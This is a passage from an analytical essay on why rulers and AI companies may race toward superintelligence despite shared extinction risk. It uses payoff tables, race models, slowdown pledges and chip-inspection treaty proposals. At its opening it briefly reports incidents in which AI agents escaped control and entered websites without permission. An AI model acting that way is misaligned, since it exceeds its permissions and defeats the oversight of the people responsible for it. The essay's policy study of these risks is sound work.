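The incidents probably had some effect on governments. Triolo told VOA that an agent getting into websites without permission would be a likely reason to use the new channel, and Bessent had named uncontrolled agents as a subject of the talks. But the two governments might have set up a channel without the incidents, and Trump called extinction fears a hoax about two months after the attack. He has shown no public sign that the incidents changed his mind about the larger danger.

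A ruler might even find such an incident reassuring. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, 2008) found that people deciding whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm were more willing to risk it if the rover had already survived earlier storms by luck. A ruler who hears that hundreds of agents escaped and nobody died may conclude that escaped agents are not very dangerous.

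But a ruler who reasons well may still need several incidents before he changes course. Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance that the pessimists are right and his AI project has a 50% risk of causing extinction, and a 95% chance that it has no such risk. Suppose too that a serious incident is four times as likely if the pessimists are right, and that incidents are independent of each other. The table shows how his beliefs should change, and whether he would go ahead with a gain of 0.1 or 0.5.

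| Incidents so far | Chance that the pessimists are right | Perceived risk of extinction | With a gain of 0.1 | With a gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.5% | Accept | Accept |
| 1 | 17% | 8.7% | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 46% | 23% | Refuse | Accept |
| 3 | 77% | 39% | Refuse | Refuse |

Here two rulers start with the same beliefs and learn the same things from each incident. A ruler who gains no more than a citizen would stop after two incidents, while one who gains five times as much would need a third. If extinction comes after the second incident and before a third, the ruler with more to gain will never have had a reason to stop.

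## Why a shared danger need not produce restraint

A ruler who wants exactly what the citizens want may still fail to get it. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that a ruler can keep everyone safe by refusing a gamble. But if a rival state can take the same gamble, refusing may barely reduce the danger and may give the rival the lead.

### Two states that could build

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that each of two states can either build a superintelligence or hold back. If neither builds, life in both keeps its present value of 1. If both build, they hurry, and the risk of extinction is 20%. Neither gets ahead, so life is still worth 1 if humanity survives, and the expected value is 0.80.

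If one state builds alone, it can be a little more careful, so the risk is 15%. Survivors on its side have 1 + g, and survivors on the other side have 0.9 because they face a much stronger rival. With the risk included, the other side's average is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765. The table shows the average value to a ruler of each choice.

| Ruler's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | 0.765 |
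| Build, with g = 0.1 | 0.935 | 0.80 |
| Build, with g = 0.5 | 1.275 | 0.80 |

If the rival builds, a ruler does better by building too, even though this raises the risk of extinction from 15% to 20%. If the rival holds back, his choice depends on his gain, g. A ruler with a gain of 0.1 also holds back, because building alone would give him only 0.935. A ruler with a gain of 0.5 builds whatever the rival does. The better choice changes from holding back to building at a gain of about 0.18, the threshold the odds formula gives for a 15% risk.

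When two rulers with gains of 0.5 face each other, both build and each ends up with 0.80, although each would have had 1 if both had held back. Both would therefore gladly sign a treaty not to build, but would break it if they thought they could get away with it. Citizens with a gain of 0.1 would want to sign the treaty and keep it. One ruler with a large gain is enough to end mutual restraint, because a cautious rival who expects that ruler to build will build as well.

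Below the switch, a larger gain still makes restraint more fragile. A ruler who is unsure about the rival has to weigh the two columns of the table by how likely each is:

| Ruler's gain (g) | Lowest chance of the rival holding back at which the ruler does too |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% |
| 0.10 | 35% |
| 0.15 | 61% |
| 0.17 | 86% |
| 0.18 or more | No chance is high enough |

At a gain of 0.1, a ruler can be rather suspicious of the other side and still hold back, but at 0.17 he needs to be nearly sure that the other side will hold back too. These figures depend on the 15% risk from building alone. If that risk were 50%, a ruler would need a gain of 1 before he wanted to cheat a rival he trusted.

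### Racing with no option to stop

Economists and philosophers have published several models of an AI race, and the best-known one leaves out the option of holding back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

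Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's safe win as no better than disaster.

The teams in this model are equally exposed to disaster, but they still run large risks. The table applies the formulas to some illustrative numbers, with capabilities between 0 and 2, to show the chance of disaster when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, when each knows only its own, and when everyone's is public.

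| Teams and enmity | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and having more teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams' knowledge of where they stand relative to each other also raises the risk. A leading team that can see a rival just behind it has to cut its own safety precautions to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

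When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.2, the same lead is enough for complete safety.

Rulers and citizens may feel very different degrees of enmity toward a rival. A rival's victory could cost a ruler his office and perhaps his freedom, while most citizens might find their lives only slightly worse. If rulers on both sides have an enmity of 1 and their citizens have an enmity of 0.2, the citizens would take every precaution in a race where their rulers would accept a 70% risk of catastrophe.

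*Racing to the Precipice* probably exaggerates the danger by forcing every team to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) similarly assumes that exactly one of two countries will build AGI. The countries choose only whether to speed up by spending less effort on reducing risk. They are more likely to speed up if the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risk is greater, but they may still speed up.

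### Trust dilemmas

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that states can hold back from a race to superintelligence and should want to. Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that people use to justify racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that states are rational, know what superintelligence could do and care above all about survival. If both are true, a race could cause a preventive war, a system too powerful for its makers to control, or the end of democracy in the country that wins.

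Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, like the example above with a gain of 0.1. It would be a prisoner's dilemma if each side did better by racing no matter what the other did, as happens with a gain of 0.5. In their illustration, two states that hold back get 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same.

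But they also describe a state that builds despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction. Suppose it also thinks that if it does not build, there is a 20% chance that China will, and that this will end either in extinction or with the United States at China's mercy. If American leaders consider these two outcomes equally bad, they will build, because 10% is less than 20%.

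Citizens may not consider Chinese domination and death equally bad. A citizen who thought that living under Chinese domination would be less than half as bad as dying, and that China would keep control of its AI system, would rather the United States not build one. The physicist Arthur Compton took a similar view of the first atomic test, which some people feared might destroy the atmosphere. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, he said that Nazi slavery would be better than taking a chance on ending mankind. An American president would have more to lose from Chinese domination than someone like Compton, and might decide differently.

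The argument has another weakness when applied to rulers. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a reason for a state to avoid superintelligence, because whoever controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. That is a good reason for citizens to oppose it, but the ruler may be the person who controls it, and may see that power as one of the best things about winning.

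The same change from a trust dilemma to a harder problem can happen in a more detailed model, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, or pause and make the technology safe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs C, so someone who cares more about winning has a smaller C. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these illustrative results:

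- If C is below about 1.6, a state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, it pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- If C is above about 8.9, it pauses even if the other races.

Suppose that C is 5 for the citizens, so they would pause if they trusted the other side. If winning matters five times as much to their ruler, and extinction is equally bad for him, his C is 1, and he would race. But if the loser of the race still got 30% of what the winner gets, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.8, and the ruler would pause if he trusted his rival. Drexler's idea of sharing the gains could therefore make restraint easier even if it did nothing to make AI safer.

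Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each state as a single actor, and that a ruling party may harm the country by making short-term decisions to stay in power. They are optimistic because experts, the public and governments have taken the danger more seriously since 2023. But the rulers who decide must themselves see C as higher, and some of them publicly dismiss the danger.

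These models do not show that a race is inevitable, and the states may not be in one yet. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American president with a gain of 0.1 has reason to trust China enough to hold back. But a president who wrongly assumes that China is racing will build superintelligence, and may start a race by doing so.

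### The heads of AI companies

The people who run AI companies do not command states, but they are a good test of the reply because they seem to meet its conditions: they would die in an extinction like everyone else, and they have said publicly that the danger is real. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) collects some of their statements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Musk has described AI as a fundamental risk to civilization.

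All three have kept building more capable AI. Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen even without him. If he is right, his company adds only a little to the danger, and he would lose any influence over the result by dropping out. But several people can reason this way at once, and together they create the race that each considers inevitable.

Amodei gives a more hopeful reason. He argues that because many companies can build powerful AI, how they build it matters a great deal, and that Anthropic can push the others to be more responsible. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz likes this approach but replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also induces others to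 race toward superintelligence. Both effects could easily be real, and outsiders have no good way to tell which is larger.

In 2026, AI companies began to ask for a way to slow down together. That July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within a nine-hour span on September 12, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace.

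NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes three steps that Amodei proposed. Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access to their offices and systems, much like employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards, with some antitrust relief so they could talk to one another. Governments would then seek a global agreement that addressed the risk of countries secretly breaking it. He prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. A model that reached a certain level of capability could advance only with evidence that it was safe.

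Calls for a joint slowdown are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem. In the example of the two states, rulers with gains of 0.1 and 0.5 would both call for a slowdown, because both prefer a payoff of 1 to 0.80. They would act differently only if the other side agreed and they had a chance to cheat. A company that is ahead may also favor a rule that slows everyone, because it would help the company keep its lead.

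A company that slows down alone gives better evidence. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no accident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its security was not good enough by January. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. The delay is more than a company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would accept, but six weeks is short, and we cannot tell whether Anthropic would accept a delay that made it lose the lead.

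Financial pressure also works against restraint. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before the announcement, and its new shareholders presumably expect growth. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and opposition from Trump stand in the way.

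Amodei now says that voluntary steps are not enough and that only a law can make every company comply. The US government could pass such a law for American companies, but rival states have no government above them to do the same. Rulers who fear one another therefore have a harder problem than the company heads do.

### Why governments underspend

Rulers and citizens may also fail to prevent a catastrophe they both want to avoid because neither group gives it enough attention. Governments spend little on preventing disasters that would kill their own voters. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more, even counting only people alive today.

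Shulman's rough calculation uses a lower value of life than Jones does. If the American government will pay up to $4 million to save one citizen, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of human extinction over the next century is 1 in 6, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested, cutting that risk by a hundredth would be worth about $2.2 trillion to Americans alone. Shulman thinks that reduction would cost far less.

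He thinks a key reason for the neglect is that voters seldom think about rare disasters. Governments spend more on flood defenses in the years after a great flood, but spending falls as people forget, even though the yearly chance of a flood has not changed. He expects the failings that left countries unprepared for COVID-19 to be even worse for disasters that have never happened.

Short political terms make this worse. If a 1 in 6 risk of extinction were spread evenly over a century, the chance in any four years would be about 0.7%. If a president removed the danger completely for one term, there would be a more than 99% chance that extinction would not have happened in that term anyway. Voters would see the sacrifices but no benefit. They also could not punish a president for failing to prevent extinction, because none of them would be alive.

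A president may fail to restrain AI even if he is no safer from it than the voters are. Most people may tell pollsters they want strict rules on AI, but they can still choose a president for his promises about jobs and prices. The president and the voters are then both ignoring a danger they share.

### Whether inspections can replace trust

Advocates of a treaty reply that states don't need to trust one another if they can check each other's compliance. The most detailed proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Under this proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people keep using today's AI.

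They would enforce this mainly through computer chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and few companies can make them. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and send inspectors to check how owners use them. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require its approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. H100s are powerful AI chips made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research that could make smaller training runs dangerous.

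In his essay for Persuasion, Miotti adds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Large data centers use as much power as small cities, and satellites can photograph them. A state would therefore find it hard to build a superintelligence secretly with present methods. But those methods may change, and Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

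Inspections also reveal things that states want to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to catch a cheat but not so much that they endanger the country they inspect. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman draw on this argument but think the problem is manageable for superintelligence, since a state could keep its largest training centers away from its military computers. If a treaty collapsed, however, each side would know from the inspections exactly how close the other was to superintelligence, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

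Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such an agreement the United States would give up its lead and everyone would lose some of the benefits of better AI, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. But they think that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that the United States would achieve little by stopping alone, because a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

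How much inspections would help depends on the ruler's gain. In the two-state example, a ruler with a gain of 0.1 only needs to believe that the rival is at least 35% likely to hold back, and even fairly poor inspections might convince him. Katzke and Futerman are right that verification can be far from perfect in a case like this.

With a gain of 0.5, reassurance alone does not help, because this ruler is most tempted to build when he is sure that the rival will not. To be deterred, he has to expect to be caught and to suffer for it. If inspectors would catch him early enough for the rival to build as well, leaving both sides with 0.80, cheating leaves him worse off on average when the chance of detection is above about 58%. The rival's threat to build in response is believable, because the rival would rather build than fall behind, but carrying it out would expose everyone to a 20% risk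 of extinction.

A safer treaty would stop the project and punish the ruler in some other way, such as sanctions that hurt him personally. If the punishment lowered his payoff by 0.3, a 48% chance of detection would be enough to deter him. If inspectors only made him stop, he would lose nothing by trying.
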